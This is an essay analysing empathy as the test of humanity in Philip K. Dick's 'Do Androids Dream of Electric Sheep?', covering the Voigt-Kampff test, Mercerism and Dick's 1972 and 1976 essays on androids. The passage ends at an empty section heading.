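# Philip K. Dick's "Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?" and empathy as the test of humanity

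## The 1968 novel: its world, its religion and its rule about empathy

*Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?* (1968), by Philip K. Dick, is an American science-fiction novel about a bounty hunter who works for the San Francisco police and kills escaped androids. The androids are servants manufactured from living tissue, and they look and talk like people. Ridley Scott's film *Blade Runner* (1982) is a loose adaptation that changes too much to be used as evidence about the book.

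The society in the novel holds that humans feel empathy and androids don't, so killing an android isn't murder. The police say "retire" instead. Iran Deckard challenges this rule on the first page when she calls her husband Rick, the bounty hunter, a hired murderer. He answers that he has never killed a human being, and she replies, "Just those poor andys."

Empathy can be affective, which means sharing what another being feels, or cognitive, which means working out what it feels without necessarily sharing it. The rule is mostly about affective empathy, since Deckard finds that androids feel no joy at another creature's success and no grief at its defeat. The rule combines the claim that androids have no empathy with the claim that a being without empathy has no moral status, meaning that nobody can have moral obligations to it. The second claim could be false even if the first is true.

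### The world after the war

The original text opens on 3 January 1992, and the reference article *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep? by Philip K. Dick* (Kincaid, 2022) also dates the plot to 1992. Some later printings have other dates. A 1996 edition quoted in *The Dangers of Individualism and the Human Relationship to Technology* (Sims, 2009) has 2019 where the older text has 1990.

World War Terminus has left radioactive dust over most of the planet, and no one remembers why the war began or who won it. The owls died first, then the other birds, then one species after another, until people stopped reading the daily notices of extinction. Many survivors have left for Mars and the other colonies. The United Nations gives every emigrant a free android, adapted from a wartime weapon called the Synthetic Freedom Fighter, and a television advertisement for these servants uses nostalgia for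 the Southern states before the American Civil War. Those who stay on Earth risk becoming "specials", people whom the authorities class as damaged by fallout and bar from emigrating. Dick writes that a special "ceased, in effect, to be part of mankind", so this society excludes some humans as well as androids.

With so few animals left, everyone has a duty to own one and look after it. Failing to do so was a crime just after the war, but by the time of the story the neighbours merely think it immoral and "anti-empathic". Animals are also bought and sold, and Deckard carries a worn copy of Sidney's catalogue, which lists the going price of each species and marks the extinct ones with an E. He and Iran had a real sheep, Groucho, until it got tetanus from a piece of baling wire. He replaced it with an electric one and keeps this secret with help from the repair firm, whose drivers dress as vets.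 He has come to hate the electric sheep, which he must tend as if it were alive. It doesn't know that he exists, and it occurs to him that the androids are like that too.

The bounty on an android is a thousand dollars, and Deckard gets his chance to earn the money for a real animal when eight androids reach Earth from Mars, where they have killed humans. Their new Nexus-6 brains make them cleverer than some people. The department's senior bounty hunter has retired two when the third shoots him during a Voigt-Kampff test, which police use to detect androids by their bodily reactions to described scenes. That leaves six for Deckard, and all six are dead within about a day. He puts the money from the first three towards a live goat, but Rachael Rosen, an android who belongs to the manufacturer, pushes it off his roof.

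A second plot follows John Isidore, a special of low intelligence, insultingly called a "chickenhead". He drives a truck for a firm that repairs artificial animals and lives alone in a suburban block of a thousand empty apartments. The last three androids, Pris Stratton and the couple Roy and Irmgard Baty, hide there. Isidore shelters them, delighted that anybody needs him, and Deckard later kills them in the building.

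### Deckard's theory of empathy

Early in the book, at his desk with the Nexus-6 specifications, Deckard goes over his explanation of why androids lack empathy. Intelligence exists throughout the animal kingdom, even in spiders, but empathy seems to exist only among humans. He reasons that empathy probably requires an intact group instinct, which a solitary hunter such as a spider has no use for. Empathy would even harm predators, because a spider or cat that felt its prey's wish to live would starve. Empathy must therefore belong to plant-eaters, or to omnivores that can give up meat. It lets herd animals share in one another's happiness, though they also share in one another's suffering. Because androids lack empathy, Deckard concludes that they are solitary predators.

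The theory is weak as biology, since wolves and lions eat meat and hunt in groups. Sims points out that the novel came before Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene* (1976) and that readers who know later evolutionary theory may not find its biology credible. The theory also fits the androids badly, since the Nexus-6s escaped together and the three in Isidore's building settle their disagreements by voting. Dick gives the reader good reason to distrust it when the narrator immediately adds that Deckard likes to think of androids as predators because "it made his job palatable".

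Deckard doesn't notice that if a lack of empathy were enough to make killing acceptable, it would also be acceptable to kill spiders and cats, which his society treasures. A live spider sells for over a hundred dollars. Isidore brings in a cat he mistook for a faulty machine, and when it turns out to have been a real cat, now dead, his employer curses the loss of one more living creature. Society protects these animals for some reason other than their having empathy, perhaps because they are alive or only because they are rare, but it doesn't protect androids, which are also organic.

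Deckard gets the rest of his justification from Mercerism, the religion of nearly everyone he knows. Its central figure, Wilbur Mercer, told his followers, "You shall kill only the killers." Mercerism never defines the Killers, so believers can decide for themselves who they are. To Deckard, an escaped android that has murdered its master and cares nothing for animals is a Killer.

Much later, Deckard reads in the police file on Roy Baty that Baty stole mind-fusing drugs on Mars and experimented with them, hoping to give androids a shared experience like that of Mercerism. The attempt failed, and Deckard reflects that a deliberately built-in defect shuts androids out. This fits poorly with his comparison of androids to spiders, because spiders evolved to live alone, whereas a manufacturer chose to leave empathy out of androids. The police then treat its absence as grounds for killing them.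 Sims suggests a motive for withholding concern from androids: people who felt for them would find it hard to keep them as slaves. Jones (2025) argues that the novel's "normal" humans monopolise empathy at the expense of specials as well as androids. This fairly describes how people treat Isidore, though he can take part in the religion as fully as anyone, and he says that Mercer doesn't mind about his intelligence.

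While researching *The Man in the High Castle*, his earlier novel about a world in which Germany and Japan won the Second World War, Dick read the writings of real people who lacked empathy. According to a recollection reproduced on the website Philip K. Dick Fans, he read captured Gestapo papers, including private journals, in the university library at Berkeley. In an interview about *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?* and *Blade Runner*, he told the writer Paul Sammon that his interest in telling authentic humans from "androids" began during that research. He pointed to the diary of an SS man who complained that the cries of starving children kept him awake at night.

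### Inside the empathy box

The central practice of Mercerism is using an empathy box, which Dick describes in the second chapter. Isidore has just switched off his television, and the silence of the empty building frightens him so much that he can't face the stairs. He goes to his empathy box, a black device with a screen and two handles. At first the screen shows random colours. When he grips the handles, he sees a bare brown hillside and an old man in a robe struggling up it. Then the living room fades, and his own feet scrape on the loose stones. He has become Mercer, and so has everyone else who is holding the handles at that moment, on Earth or in the colonies. He hears their thoughts as a babble in his head.

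Somebody he can't see throws a rock that hits his arm. He wonders why he is up there alone, and the others interrupt to say that they felt it too, on the left arm, and that it hurts. This joining of minds is called fusion.

Mercer's past comes to Isidore as if he were remembering it. As a boy, Mercer could bring dead animals back to life. The law forbade this, but he carried on in secret until the people he calls the killers destroyed the part of his brain that did it. He sank into the "tomb world", a pit of bones, and could not climb out until the bones around him grew back into living creatures. Mercer then climbs the hill and dies at the top, and the cycle starts again. Isidore lets go before that point. His arm is bleeding, and he washes the cut at the bathroom sink. Old people have died during the last part of the climb, and some buildings in town keep a doctor ready with equipment to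 restart the heart.

Fusion matters to the rule about killing because Deckard treats it as evidence. Almost any human can achieve it, including chickenheads, but androids can't make sense of it. His reliance on it is odd, since he rarely uses the empathy box himself and his wife thinks he has never learned to use it properly.

### Mercer exposed

Mercer has a rival in Buster Friendly, a comedian who is on television and radio for twenty-three hours a day and mocks the empathy boxes. Buster is secretly an android. On the night when Deckard comes for the last three fugitives, Buster broadcasts a long-promised exposé of Mercer. Enlarged pictures show brushstrokes on the sky behind Mercer, and a former Hollywood special-effects man recognises the set. Buster's researchers have also found the actor who played Mercer, an old drinker in Indiana named Al Jarry. He made a series of fifteen-minute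 films for an employer he never met, with soft plastic for rocks and ketchup for blood.

The androids in Isidore's apartment have waited months for this broadcast. Irmgard Baty explains that fusion is how humans prove they can do something androids can't, and that without it an android has only their word that they feel empathy at all. Her husband, Roy, goes further and calls the whole experience of empathy a swindle. If he were right, the difference that justifies the bounty hunters' work would vanish. But the androids' behavior while they listen counts against him. Pris cuts the legs off a live spider that Isidore found on the stairs, to see whether it can walk on four, and when it won't move, Roy holds a lit match to it. Isidore drowns it to end its misery.

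Roy's argument has a gap. Buster has shown that the pictures are fake, but believers care about the company of the other people holding the handles, who aren't in the film. Soft plastic rocks also don't explain Isidore's cut arm, the bruise on Iran's wrist, or the blood that runs down Deckard's face after he tries the box himself. Pris sees some of this, or at least doubts that the broadcast will end the religion.

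The broadcast exposing Mercer doesn't end Isidore's faith. He collapses into a vision of the tomb world, where Mercer comes to him and cheerfully admits everything, including the painted sky, the whisky and the name Al Jarry. "I am a fraud," he says, and adds that the androids will have trouble understanding why nothing has changed. He hands back the spider with its legs restored. Isidore then finds his hands on the empathy box, so this could all be fusion or delirium, but he still has a spider and goes outside to set it free. A few minutes later Mercer appears to Deckard in a corridor, with no box in sight, and saves his life by warning him that Pris is behind him on the stairs. Dick never explains how a hired actor's image can do this. He also shows very few believers after the broadcast, and the story stops the next day, so it's unclear what became of the religion at large. Iran, at least,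 still explains the world by Mercer's story on the last pages.

### Company or control

Sims thinks the empathy box does what its users believe it does. On this reading, the main problem in the novel's world is loneliness, because the war's survivors are scattered across several planets and half-empty cities, and the box relieves it. Users keep their own awareness and gain an awareness of everyone else, so technology helps them become human again. There is good evidence for this on the evening when Deckard brings home the goat. Iran wants to fuse at once so that others can share their happiness, and she thinks it would be immoral to keep it to themselves. She remembers once feeling the grief of a stranger whose animal had died, and how the other users' joys cheered that person up.

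The best evidence for the opposite view comes from the same evening. When the telephone rings, Iran passes it to her husband and goes to the box. Deckard stands there "conscious of his own aloneness", and when he lays a hand on her she doesn't notice. Galvan (1997), in *Entering the Posthuman Collective*, argues that the box is meant to separate people, because those who sit alone in front of a screen can't act together against a government. Mercer is also a lawbreaker, so his followers can vent their rebellious feelings through him without leaving the living room. They keep coming back because the image stirs up a longing for company that it never quite satisfies. Galvan also cites the official support for Mercerism: the head of the United Nations says that mankind needs more empathy, and the American and Soviet police credit the religion with reducing crime.

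The novel shows government approval of Mercerism but leaves open who paid Al Jarry, so Galvan goes too far in writing as if the government had made Mercer's image. The suggestion that a would-be Hitler could steer the fused minds comes from Buster, who has his own reasons for making it. Galvan's model of a screen broadcasting to isolated viewers also suits television better than the empathy box, whose users answer one another. She is much more convincing about how isolated users are in the room where they use the box. Iran joins a crowd of strangers and turns away from a husband who has just been trying to tell her about the worst day of his working life. Isidore has used the box for years, yet after less than a day with the androids he decides that a person has to live with other people, and at the end he is moving into town to find company.

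Galvan thinks Deckard does reach a truer empathy in the end. After the killings, Deckard flies to a dead region near the Oregon border and climbs a hill, where a stone hits him as stones hit Mercer, though he has no empathy box with him. He comes down believing that he has permanently become Mercer. Galvan interprets this as compassion that he learned from dealing with androids and that now includes them. Her main evidence is his remark about a toad that he finds there and takes home, made after Iran discovers its control panel: "The electric things have their lives, too." But he immediately calls those lives paltry. He has also told his secretary that with the box you feel you are with Mercer, but on the hill he wasn't with anyone.

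## How the novel's empathy test works, and the characters who break it

Police once caught androids with intelligence tests. These worked on the crude types of the 1970s, but later androids were too clever for them. More than fifty T-14 androids reached Earth and escaped detection, some for up to a year. Then the Pavlov Institute in the Soviet Union devised an empathy test, the Voigt scale, which Lurie Kampff later altered. By the time of the story, the resulting Voigt-Kampff test is the only one Deckard's department uses.

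### What the instruments measure

The equipment fits in a briefcase. Deckard sticks a wire-mesh disk to the subject's cheek to measure blushing by the widening of the small blood vessels. He shines a thin beam of light into one eye to record slight changes in the tension of the eye muscles. Each instrument moves a needle on a dial marked in green and red. Deckard explains that people can control their breathing, pulse and skin conductivity, but not blushing.

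He then describes a situation, and the subject says as fast as possible how he or she would react. Deckard ignores the spoken answer and watches how far and how soon the needles move. He usually needs six or seven questions. Most involve harm to animals, sometimes hidden among distracting details. In one, the subject's husband likes a magazine picture of a nude girl lying on a bearskin rug. A human in this society should react to the bearskin, but Deckard expects an android to focus on the other details.

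The test is meant to detect affective empathy, so a subject with excellent cognitive empathy, who knows exactly what a decent person would say, can still fail. It does this only indirectly, because a blush shows that the subject is upset but not whether the cause is the animal's suffering or just the breaking of a taboo.

Timing matters because, as Sims explains, a human's first emotional response is instinctive, while an android needs an extra fraction of a second to imitate one. But Deckard says that android bodies are capable of these reactions and that the questions don't trigger them. If so, the questions shouldn't make an android blush at all, yet the blush does come, late. The delay may only mean that androids reach the reaction by a longer route, just as a person who hears a joke in a second language may laugh late and still find it funny.

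Bone marrow analysis would prove whether someone is an android, but it is slow and painful on a living person, and the courts have ruled that forcing anyone to take it violates the protection against self-incrimination. The police can use the Voigt-Kampff test because the government was already testing people constantly to find specials, and the police quietly added their own test. They run the marrow analysis on corpses, so they can prove that a killing was lawful only afterward.

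### Rachael Rosen's examination

Deckard's superior, Inspector Harry Bryant, isn't sure the test works on the Nexus-6. He sends Deckard to Seattle to try it on a sample at the Rosen Association, the manufacturer, and plans to include some humans without telling him which they are. Eldon Rosen, who speaks for the company, offers his eighteen-year-old niece Rachael as the first subject.

Deckard describes nine situations to Rachael Rosen, eight of them involving animals. A calfskin wallet sends both gauge needles into the red. A boy's butterfly collection and killing jar move them less, and a wasp on her wrist, which she says she would kill, hardly moves them. She overlooks a bearskin rug. When a cook drops a live lobster into boiling water, she cries out in horror but the needles stay still, and Deckard decides that her response is correct in form but simulated. A stag's head over a fireplace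 moves the needles only into the green, and a bullfight poster produces no real reading. The one question without an animal concerns an abortion, a crime that carries a life sentence in her world, and both needles swing into the red. After the last question, in which raw oysters disturb her more than boiled dog, Deckard tells her that she is an android.

Eldon says Deckard is wrong about Rachael. According to him, she was born on a spaceship bound for Proxima and spent fourteen years on it with nine adults and a tape library, so she scored as an android might. The defence is clever because the questions do depend on upbringing. Plenty of people in 1968 carried calfskin wallets and ate lobster without qualms, and they might well have failed the test. Eldon adds that the police have very probably killed real humans with underdeveloped empathy.

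Deckard believes him. A hidden camera has recorded the mistake, and the Rosens offer him their supposedly extinct owl if he keeps using the test and makes a deal with them. He haggles over who would own the chicks and who would inherit the owl, although he has just heard that his test marks innocent people for death.

As the Rosens leave him to think it over, Deckard notices that Rachael calls the owl "it" rather than "her". Panka, in *Policing the Boundaries*, treats this as intuition rather than reasoning, because Rachael had earlier called a raccoon "him". The clue is even weaker because Deckard himself had asked on the roof how much she would want "for it", and the owl turns out to be artificial.

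Rick calls Rachael back for one more question. Stroking his briefcase, he remarks that it is made of genuine human babyhide. The needles swing wildly, but only after a pause, whereas a human would have reacted at once. Her supposed upbringing on a spaceship can't explain the delay, since nobody needs to have grown up on Earth to find the remark horrifying. Eldon then admits that she is an android and that she didn't know. She therefore can't have been pretending, so if her response was "simulated", the word must describe how her body works rather than an intention to deceive.

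Deckard leaves without testing the other nine subjects. Back in San Francisco, he assures Bryant that the test works on the Nexus-6, based on a single late reading from one android.

### Humans who fail and androids who pass

Before the trip, Bryant had warned Deckard that a group of psychiatrists in Leningrad wanted to try the test on selected schizoid and schizophrenic patients with flattening of affect, or greatly reduced emotional response. They believed a small class of humans would fail. "You'd be wrong, but by then they'd be dead," Bryant says.

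Deckard concedes that flattened affect is exactly what the scale measures. He starts to cite an article in which Kampff compared the patients' reduced empathy with something "superficially similar", presumably in androids, but Bryant interrupts before he can explain the difference. Deckard then argues that such patients would be in institutions. Bryant agrees, except for someone whose breakdown was so recent that nobody had noticed, and Deckard puts the odds of that at a million to one.

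If he means that one person in a million would wrongly fail, mistakes could still be common among those marked for killing. Suppose the police checkpoints test a million people and eight androids, and catch every android. One human would fail too, so one in nine of those marked would be a person. Bryant expects the department could keep such a mistake quiet more or less indefinitely.

Dick took much of this from psychiatry. Anthony Wolk (1995), whose work Sims discusses, traced the test almost entirely to J. S. Kasanin's writings on schizophrenia and remarked that androids, like schizophrenics, do badly on it. Sims objects that this comparison puts things in the wrong order, because failing the test leads to death, not to a hospital. An android would be glad to pass for a patient, so the confusion endangers only the patients. Sims is right about who bears the risk, and Dick even includes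 an android who gains from a similar confusion. Max Polokov, who shot the senior bounty hunter Dave Holden, was posing as a badly deteriorated special, and Bryant thinks the act made Holden forget he was dealing with an android.

The opposite error, an android who passes, is harder to notice because the police would take it for a human and stop looking. Deckard recalls that no T-14 ever beat the Voigt test, "insofar, at least, as was known", and Panka points to that phrase as a reason for doubt. The worry about the Nexus-6 is that it may be clever enough to pass.

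No android in the story passes the test. Panka still calls it a spectacular failure with androids and says it works only once, when Deckard tries it on himself. This goes too far, since the test gives the right answer for both Rachael and Phil Resch, a bounty hunter Deckard tests later. But Panka is right that it does very little in practice, because Deckard never gets a completed reading from any of the six androids on his list.

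### Luba Luft and the other police station

Luba Luft, who sings with the San Francisco Opera, is the only one of the six whom Deckard begins to test. He finds her rehearsing Mozart's *The Magic Flute* and thinks she is as good as the famous sopranos on his tapes. In her dressing room he tells her that an android doesn't care what happens to other androids. She replies that he must be one, then, since his job is to kill them. She offers to take the test if he takes it first.

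Deckard asks the questions anyway. She doesn't know what a wasp is and asks for the German word, and by the time he remembers it she has forgotten the question. A question about boiled dog reminds her of something she read about the Philippines. She takes Currier and Ives, the American printmakers, for a kind of curry. The needles swing in all directions, and Deckard can't tell whether she is doing it on purpose. Either way, the reading is useless, because a reaction time means nothing while the subject is still working out the question. A human with poor English could produce the same reading.

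Then the disk comes off her cheek and rolls under the dressing table. Deckard gets down to find it, and when he stands up she is pointing a laser at him. She could kill him, but she calls the police and complains that he has been asking obscene questions.

The officer who arrives has never heard of Deckard and takes him to a Hall of Justice on Mission Street. Deckard has worked in the city for years but has never seen the building, which has a desk sergeant, a laboratory and its own bounty hunters. Inspector Garland questions him there, finds his own name next on Deckard's list and sends for Phil Resch.

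Resch's department has never heard of the Voigt-Kampff test and uses the Boneli Reflex-Arc Test, which doesn't measure feelings. The subject presses a button at a sound or a flash of light, and a reflex in the upper spine takes several microseconds longer in an android. Ten tries are supposed to be enough, but in reality they wouldn't be, since human reaction times vary by thousands of microseconds from one try to the next. If the Boneli test works, the police don't need an empathy test to find androids, though they may still need one to feel justified in killing them.

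While Resch is fetching the equipment, Garland admits that he is an android and says that Resch is one too but doesn't know it. When Resch comes back, Garland raises a weapon and Resch shoots him. Deckard and Resch then walk out through a lobby full of apparent policemen.

Panka shows that the episode never fits the rest of the plot. Garland seems to have come from Mars only months ago, yet Resch remembers working under him for three years. False memories would explain this if Resch were an android, but he isn't, and he says they don't work in humans. Deckard never tells Bryant about the station, either. In notes that Panka quotes, Dick thought this "small plot-element" could be cut entirely. Panka considers it central, partly because Deckard briefly experiences being a suspect. The episode also leaves the test as the only evidence that might clear him, since his badge and his telephone call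 to Bryant count for nothing and a strange woman answers when he rings home.

### Phil Resch passes

The two men find Luft at an Edvard Munch exhibition. Resch stops in front of *The Scream* and says this must be how an android feels. Luft asks Deckard for a reproduction of another picture, *Puberty*, and he spends twenty-five dollars of his own money on a book that contains it. She tells him an android would never have done that, and she taunts Resch by calling him an android. In the elevator Resch loses his temper and shoots her in the stomach. Deckard kills her as she screams, then burns the book to ash.

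Deckard now hopes that Resch is an android, because that would explain why Resch likes killing. Resch is frightened enough to offer Deckard his squirrel, Buffy, whom he loves and combs every other day. Deckard gives him the Voigt-Kampff test, and Resch turns out to be human.

Resch is correctly labelled human, but the label doesn't explain what Deckard finds repellent in him. Deckard suggests that Resch has a defect nobody tests for, a lack of empathy towards androids. "Of course we don't test for that," Resch says. He argues that if people felt for androids as they do for animals, the Nexus-6s would overpower them, and that bounty hunters are the barrier between the two.

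Resch's defense of the gap in the test is revealing because it rests on what the police need rather than on anything about androids. Panka argues that "human" is a political category, and that the people drawing the line choose a trait they have and the others lack. The history of the tests fits this fairly well, since empathy replaced intelligence as the criterion once androids had plenty of intelligence. A more mundane explanation is that the police needed a test that still worked.

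Okapal (2023), in *Disentangling Human Nature from Moral Status*, reports that the critic Kim Stanley Robinson groups the characters by whether they are humane or cruel as well as by whether they are human or android. Robinson counts Isidore and Deckard as humane humans, Resch as a cruel human, Luft as a humane android, and the Batys as cruel androids. This grouping describes the characters better than the empathy test does, but it oversimplifies Resch, who dotes on his squirrel, and Deckard, who goes on killing androids.

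Resch's result makes Deckard wonder about himself. He sticks the disk to his own cheek, asks Resch to read the dials, and describes riding in an elevator with a captured android whom somebody suddenly kills. The needles reach 2.8 and 3.3, which Resch calls no particular response. When Deckard adds that the android is female, the needles rise to 4.0 and 6. Deckard says a human shows about the same response to most of the questions, and he concludes that he can feel empathy for certain androids, though not all. He believes he could have killed Resch without feeling anything if Resch had turned out to be an android.

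Deckard's test of himself is a poor measurement. He ignores the timing of his response, though timing exposed Rachael, and he makes up the question himself, about a death in which he has just taken part. Resch says Deckard's reaction is only sexual, and the readings can't rule this out, since they rose at the word "female". Deckard's actions before the test are better evidence of his empathy. He bought Luft the book, and after her death he wanted to give up the job, protesting that the planet could have used such a singer.

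### Do the androids lack empathy?

The best evidence for the police view is the scene in which Pris cuts off a spider's legs. When Isidore begs her to stop, she asks whether the spider is worth something. It doesn't seem to occur to her that he minds for the spider's sake. Deckard has heard of two androids who looked after animals, but he says such attempts generally fail because the animals die. When he remarks that androids don't cover for each other under stress, Garland agrees and says they seem to lack a talent humans have, which he believes is called empathy.

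But the androids do care about one another, contrary to what Deckard told Luft. Pris is overjoyed when the Batys reach her, and her joy vanishes when she hears which of their friends are dead. Roy cries out in anguish when Deckard kills Irmgard. Rachael later says that she had been friends with the fugitives for two years, although this is hard to reconcile with the scene in which she learns that she is an android.

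Attachment isn't quite empathy, because someone can miss a friend without ever having shared the friend's feelings. Irmgard comes closer to empathy. While Pris mutilates the spider, Irmgard says that it upsets her terribly to see Isidore standing by the sink and not speaking. She notices a human's distress and is upset by it, even if the spider's suffering doesn't upset her.

Androids might also learn empathy by imitation. Babies copy the faces around them, and before they are a year old they start to look where other people point. If sharing feelings grows out of this, beings who spend their days copying humans might learn it too. Luft says she has spent her life since leaving Mars imitating humans. On this view, Rachael's late blush was a genuine reaction that she had learned.

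However, androids could copy the right behaviour without feeling anything, as the police suspect. They also have little time to learn, since they have no childhood and their bodies wear out after about four years. Dick leaves open whether there is feeling behind their behaviour, and the test can't settle this because nearly all of its questions are about animals and none is about androids. Even a perfectly accurate result would show only that androids react weakly or late to the things it describes, so Pris could fail every question and still grieve for her friends.

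### The electric toad

At the end, Deckard brings home a toad, a species supposed to be extinct and one that Mercer loved above almost every other. Deckard is elated until Iran shows him that the toad is electric. He says that he is glad to know, then corrects himself to "I'd prefer to know." He makes his remark about the lives of electric things only after this.

Panka notes that critics often quote the remark about electric lives but seldom the earlier reply. If Deckard thought a machine's life equal to an animal's, he would have little reason to care which kind of toad he had. Panka concludes that he still distinguishes machines from animals but now pities the machines, where before he felt contempt. That seems right, since he hated his electric sheep only the day before, and the toad is no more aware of him than the sheep was. The toad is a much simpler machine than Luba Luft, and Deckard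 has no reason to think it feels anything, but he grants it a life of its own without testing it for empathy. Iran lets him sleep and orders accessories for the toad.

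## Dick redraws the line: the essays of 1972 and 1976

In the novel, an android is something made in a factory. Four years later Dick was using the word for people too, and by 1976 he thought a being's origin had no bearing on whether it was an android.

### The Vancouver speech

Dick set out the new meaning in *The Android and The Human* (1972), his guest-of-honour speech to a science-fiction convention in Vancouver. According to the convention history *VCON 2 (1972)*, he gave it at the Biltmore Hotel on Saturday 19 February to fewer than a hundred people. A bookseller's catalogue gives March, but the local newspaper rules that out. Walsh (1972) announced the talk on 18 February in *Science-fiction...comes of age*, and quoted it at length three days later in *Canada Gains A Noted Science Fiction Writer* (1972). Walsh adds that Dick had given a modified version at the University of British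 Columbia on the Thursday, and liked Vancouver so much that he had arranged to sell his California house and stay. The magazine *SF Commentary* printed the speech that December, with a letter in which Dick said he had tried to sum up "an entire lifetime of developing thought".

Dick opens with a worry about treating people as objects. He says psychologists consider it a sign of maturity to stop seeing life in stones and trees, but a man who does so may come to see his friends as lifeless too.

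Machines, meanwhile, are becoming more like living things. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in machines and animals), hoped to learn about people by studying machines. When two drives conflicted in one of Grey Walter's robot turtles, for instance, its confused behaviour might shed light on neurosis. Dick proposes the reverse, using what we know about ourselves to understand what our machines are doing. He doesn't attribute motives to them, since a pistol is built to shoot people but doesn't want to. But he borrows the philosopher Spinoza's idea that a falling stone, if it could reason, would believe it wanted to fall. Human beings may also be moved by drives that they mistake for choices, so people and computers "may meet each other halfway". Dick imagines a man called Fred White who shoots a robot and is surprised to see it weep and bleed. The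 dying robot shoots back and is just as surprised to see smoke rise from the electric pump that it had taken for White's heart.

If robots can bleed and men can give off smoke, their materials no longer show which of them is human, so Dick asks what in our behaviour is specifically human. He starts from the opposite, defining an android as a person who has become a means to somebody else's end, either by allowing it or through manipulation he never noticed. Dick calls using people this way "the greatest evil imaginable", even when the end is good, and says that governments have made a science of it. People can be used this way only if they are obedient and predictable, just as a flashlight is useful only if it lights up reliably.

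This is why Dick puts his hopes in Californian teenagers. He prefers the boy who smuggles four friends into a drive-in cinema in the trunk of his car to the protester who sits down in front of a troop train. He thinks organised protest is only one group using force against another, whereas the boy just ignores the sign.

By this standard, some of the novel's androids seem human, and Deckard seems more like an android. The Nexus-6s killed their masters and fled, and Luba Luft disrupted the police test, while Deckard kills whoever is on his list. Dick had partly recognized this in the novel itself, in 1968. On the evening Deckard brings home a goat, he reflects that Mercer suffers but at least "isn't required to violate his own identity" (quoted in McInnis, *The Posthuman Vision of Philip K. Dick*, 2018).

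Dick comes to the subject of feeling in the speech through medicine. He fears that tranquillisers and lithium make patients predictable but damage the soul. He then discusses the schizoid personality, a psychiatric type who thinks his way through life and shows "a continual paucity of feeling". He recalls a schizoid man who claimed that he received signals from others but could not generate any until an injection recharged him. Dick thought this man had turned himself and everyone around him into things. But the word "empathy" never occurs in the speech. Dick says schizoids and androids share a "mechanical, reflex quality", which is a different complaint from the one the police make in the novel.

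### The pigeon and the Coca-Cola crates

Dick suggests that the essence of the android mind may be "the inability to make exceptions". His example is a pigeon that somebody once tried as a quality inspector on an assembly line. Thousands of parts went past it, and it could see flaws too small for a human inspector to notice. When it saw a bad part, it pecked a button that rejected the part and dropped a grain of corn. The pigeon could work for eighteen hours without tiring. When the corn ran out, it kept rejecting bad parts until somebody had to remove it from its perch by force.

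Dick says he would have cheated in the pigeon's place. An honest pigeon would starve if no bad part came along for days, so he would have pecked the button whenever he was hungry. He suggests that an android would sooner die than reject a good part, while an authentic human would reject one now and then out of boredom.

The example is weaker than Dick thinks. People often admire someone who would rather starve than cheat, and Dick himself describes the pigeon's honesty as integrity. It is also easy to build a machine that rejects parts at random. Finally, Dick uses the pigeon as a model of the android, though in the novel it would have been precious because it is a living animal.

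Dick's next point, about suffering, makes the idea clearer. He argues that certain agonising situations create a human "on the spot". An android in trouble repeats its one response, like an insect that keeps raising its wings, and the response either works or fails. A person tries one thing after another as each fails, and the effort changes him. So people make the exceptions that matter when the old response has stopped working, not at random.

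Dick sees this struggle in medieval sculptures of the dead Christ in his mother's arms, where Christ has the exhausted face of a man who tried everything. He also sees it in an eighteen-year-old he took in after her abortion. Her boyfriend had promised to marry her afterwards but then dropped her, and she had no job and nowhere to go. Dick found watching her almost unbearable and could do nothing "except be with her". He is describing affective empathy without using the term, but the empathy is his own, and he doesn't list it among the things that made her human. He also rejects the idea that suffering ennobles people. He claims only that the android either never went through such an ordeal or came out of it unchanged.

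The speech ends with another girl, who was driving behind a truck loaded with cases of Coca-Cola. She waited for it to park, then filled the back of her car with as many cases as would fit. She and her friends drank free for weeks, and then she returned the empty bottles for the deposits. Dick says no android would think of doing this. He admits that it was ethically questionable, but he admires her "merry defiance" and asks God to bless her.

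Here Dick is far from the novel's criterion. The theft took nerve and imagination but no fellow feeling, and Dick doesn't consider the driver. He says that the young rebel acts out of "what might be called pure selfishness". Lawrence Sutin, who edited the posthumous collection *The Shifting Realities of Philip K. Dick* (1995), doubts that readers in crime-ridden neighbourhoods will be convinced, and he thinks the speech's jokes about rape have aged very badly. A worse difficulty is that a thoroughly callous person could qualify as human by being disobedient enough.

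### Empathy returns

Dick's second essay on the subject, *Man, Android and Machine* (1975), first appeared in 1976 in the British anthology *Science fiction at large*. Most of it is about dreams, the two halves of the brain and the nature of time, but the opening discusses androids and returns to empathy.

Dick now describes an android as a thing "generated to deceive us in a cruel way", whether or not it came from a laboratory. He argues that because androids have the same form as we do, "we must not posit a difference of essence, but a difference of behavior". Essence here means what something fundamentally is. He therefore considers a human being without empathy the same as an android built without it. By a lack of empathy he means not caring what happens to one's fellow living creatures and standing by as a spectator.

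His main example is Pris Frauenzimmer, a human character in *We Can Build You* (written in 1962 and published in 1972), not the android Pris Stratton. She designs a simulacrum, or android copy, of Abraham Lincoln. *Victimized Victimizers* (Barlow, 1991) describes her as regarding everything, even people, as the equivalent of androids. The narrator, Louis Rosen, loves her and breaks down when he realises that she can't respond to him. The Lincoln, meanwhile, acts on its own and gives advice when asked. *Products of dystopia* (Visagie, 2022) also contrasts Rosen's relationships with Pris and the simulacrum. In Dick's new sense, Pris is the android rather than the Lincoln, even though she is biologically human.

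Pris isn't quite as cold as Dick needs her to be. Barlow notes that she destroys a simulacrum of John Wilkes Booth, Lincoln's assassin, to save the Lincoln simulacrum. She evidently cares what happens to the Lincoln, even if she doesn't care what happens to Rosen.

Dick also describes the opposite case, a machine that stops in the middle of its usual work to help you. He says you will gratefully credit it with a humanity that no study of its transistors could find. A scientist who traced the wiring to look for that humanity would be like those who searched the body for the soul, found no organ for it and decided that we had none. The taxi in Dick's *Now Wait for Last Year* is a good example. It advises a man to look after his wife, who hates him and has become incurably ill. Dick also cites the little carts at the end of that novel, but they are a poor example. In the scene as Barlow retells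 it, one cart hides in a bucket from another that has nearly beaten it. The kind one is the man who built the carts from rejected missile guidance systems and set them free because he thought they deserved it.

The helpful machine makes an exception, which the pigeon couldn't do. In 1972 Dick accepted exceptions made out of hunger, boredom or mischief, but in 1976 he requires them to be made for somebody else's sake. This standard is also more demanding than the Voigt-Kampff test, since a person could blush at a described cruelty and still do nothing about a real one. In 1976 Dick dreads the figure who watches someone wear out on an endless staircase and "offers no aid", and he finds this onlooker perhaps more frightening than a killer. Irmgard Baty does badly by this measure. Isidore's misery upsets her, but in the lines McInnis quotes from the spider scene, she suggests cutting off four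 legs and hands Pris the scissors.

### Objections to the new line

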